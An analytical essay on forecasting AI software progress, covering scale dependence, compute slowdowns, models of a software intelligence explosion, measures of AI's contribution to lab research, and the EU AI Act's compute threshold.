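Past data can't settle whether software progress is independent of scale or dependent on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that slope, the index should have risen by 18 points a year if software is independent and by 15 if it is scale-dependent. Epoch AI measured 15.5 points a year after April 2024, but neither the slope nor the index is precise enough to distinguish the two cases. After the slowdown, the predictions would be 12 and 6 points a year, a visible difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*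 raises the same problem for the older data, since compute budgets grew so steadily.

The purely scale-dependent forecast is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, some would presumably look for methods that help at a fixed scale.

### How likely a slowdown is

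At 5× a year, compute grows tenfold in 17 months. At 2× a year, the same increase takes 40 months. Construction times make the slower pace plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical at that size, and a site that needs more than a gigawatt takes one to three years. Meta's Hyperion may take four or five. Companies can start several sites at once and order early, so long lead times don't necessarily slow growth, but companies must commit the money sooner. Local opposition adds to the risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

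Spending shows little sign of slowing yet. In Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list that runs to November 2026, Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. These figures include compute for serving customers as well as for training.

### The model that broke the pattern

A company's newest model doesn't always use more compute than the one before it. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes earlier GPT models as roughly 100 times larger than their predecessors and calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of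 that.

GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better. It scores 2.65 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the slope they found within the Llama families, it would take about 28 times as much compute to close that gap with compute alone. Neither forecast would have predicted this. Under pure scale dependence, less compute means a worse model, and software improving 3× a year adds only a factor of 1.6 in five months.

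The 28× is less surprising given that part of GPT-5's gain came from post-training and from reasoning at length before it answered, and that GPT-4.5 was a weak starting point. You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 is poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering. But a forecaster who watched only pre-training compute in 2025 would have got the direction of change wrong.

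### When AI systems do the research

In both forecasts, people do the research. If AI systems take it over, the rate of software progress will depend on how good those systems are. Better software lets a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements run out along the way. The debate over a "software intelligence explosion" is about which of these effects is stronger.

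Most of the analyses use a model that the economist Charles Jones developed for innovation in general. Its main parameter is the return to research, r. When the total research done so far doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the amount they do each month is proportional to the efficiency of their software, and the first doubling of total research takes a year. The second doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 1, the software is by then twice as efficient, so the second doubling also takes a year and progress stays steady. If r is 2, the software is four times as efficient, so the second doubling takes six months and the third takes three. If r is 0.5, the software is only 1.4 times as efficient, so the second doubling takes 17 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

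This is why r = 1 is the dividing line. Above it, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and with r = 2 the model reaches infinite efficiency after two years. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the result is best read as acceleration that continues until something outside the model stops it.

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, there is a simple estimate:

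r = log(yearly growth in software efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues put the growth in research effort at about 3× a year, because the leading laboratories' staff grew 2× to 3× a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3×. With that figure, r follows directly from the rate of software progress:

| Software progress per year | r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one |
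|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 1.5 times as long |
| 3× | 1.0 | the same |
| 6× | 1.6 | 0.65 times as long |
| 10× | 2.1 | 0.47 times as long |

So the published rates of software progress cover everything from a loop that soon dies down to one that explodes.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that automated research could set off such an acceleration without any additional chips. They also noted that existing estimates of r are based on software progress of 3× a year, which they considered conservative. Anson Ho agrees in his newsletter for Epoch AI, and his best guess is 10× a year. He says this correction should raise r "several-fold", but under the formula above, r only about doubles.

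### What pulls r down

Scale dependence instead lowers r, because some of the gains attributed to research in the formula come from growth in compute. With compute growing 5× a year and an exponent of 0.42, scale alone would account for software progress of 2.0× a year. If the measured rate is 3×, research accounts for the remaining 1.5×, and r falls from 1.0 to 0.4. If the measured rate is 10×, research accounts for 5.1×, and r falls from 2.1 to 1.5. This is close to the largest justifiable correction, since the exponent would be near zero between successive generations of transformers.

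Research also takes chips. Josh You estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work that never reached a released model. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

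A company with a million AI researchers and no new chips would have to divide the same experiments among them. How much this matters depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. Economists often assume that an input's effect on output matches its share of spending, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research effort by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), and the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

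Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say experts disagree about a software intelligence explosion because strong evidence is lacking. Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks will prevent an explosion, and he finds one less likely than he did before he looked into scale dependence. He doesn't rule it out, because AI researchers might find methods that work well without more compute, or build better data and training environments, which may depend less on scale. He expects automation to speed up progress in any case, and gives "something like a 15% chance" to a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year.

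### A million researchers at once

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to the usual model's assumption that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

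Some of the work also has to happen in sequence. If a new method needs ten rounds of testing, and each round requires a two-week training run, the testing takes 20 weeks whether ten AI researchers work on it or ten million. Faster chips or better simulations can shorten the rounds, but developing those also takes work.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. In his model, r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

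Copies of an AI model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and seeing when the additional agents start to duplicate one another's work. That seems feasible now, at least for small problems.

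### How much research AI systems do now

Laboratories have begun to publish measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer merged per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of the cases Anthropic compared, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

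In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart from a later OpenAI report that shows the median researcher's spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August.

These figures show that researchers use AI far more than before, but the figures are weaker evidence about progress. Lines of code and dollars measure activity, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI looked for signs of greater productivity in OpenAI's Codex codebase and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. Such days are fairly rare, so the fourfold increase doesn't mean the contributors achieved four times as much overall.

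Scores on the capabilities index have not risen faster as the spending has accelerated. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year, the same pace as before. The effect may take time to appear, since researchers have used agents heavily for only a few months. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported testing six models, including the two that led the index, on the organisation's real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

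### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, economists at METR and several universities, work out how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

r × u × k > 1

Here k is the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and u is the proportional increase in research effort for each additional ECI point. They take r as 1 and k as 6.5, so u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model increased its research productivity by more than about 15%.

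To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If productivity has since grown fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplies it by 4^(1/16), a gain of 9%. That is below the threshold, and the true figure may be lower still. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, and 2× would mean only 4% per point. Total research effort also grows by less than people's productivity, because research needs compute as well.

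The effect could have risen recently, though, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the effect over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing.

The threshold also depends on the rate of software progress. At Ho's 10× a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, which is below their current estimate of 9%. But a rate of 10× doesn't fit the record if k is 6.5. Software would have added 15 points a year and compute growth of 5× another 10, while the index rose by only 15.5. If k is instead chosen to match that rise, the threshold is 12% with software improving 10× a year and 17% with it improving 3×. The 9% estimate is below both, though not far below 12%.

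AI may also speed up some parts of the work and not others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI systems find a way to run one of them with almost no compute. Efficiency roughly doubles, and then the other process limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it mainly in work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at research benchmarks and much more slowly at other work.

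In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, so that three years of growth would happen in one. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

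### Laws with a fixed compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

A fixed number of operations buys more every year. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and three years of software progress would change the meaning of the threshold as follows:

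| Software progress per year | Effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model, by 2023 methods | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁸ | 10²² |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a capable model trained with far less compute than the threshold. It used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and scored within about a point of GPT-4 on MMLU, while GPT-4 probably used about twice the threshold. The two models are less alike on tasks other than English exam questions, but a regulator who looked only at compute would treat them as different kinds of model.

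If all software gains were scale-dependent, the threshold would hold up much better, because models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not improve until someone found a new method. That is unlikely, because better data and distillation both improve small models at a fixed amount of compute. The relevant rate here is that of catch-up progress, so the higher estimates deserve more weight than they would in a forecast of the frontier.

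Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models the law is meant to cover. They would have to lower it by a factor of three or more each year to keep covering every model above a given level of ability. If the law is meant to keep covering only the leading models, they would have to raise it about 5× a year, in line with the growth in compute. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, already used 50 times the threshold amount of compute.

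The European Commission can change the Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Act's count of training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which covers some of the compute that distillation would otherwise leave out. The count excludes the compute a model uses to answer after its release, so a company can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer without bringing it any closer to 10²⁵ FLOP.
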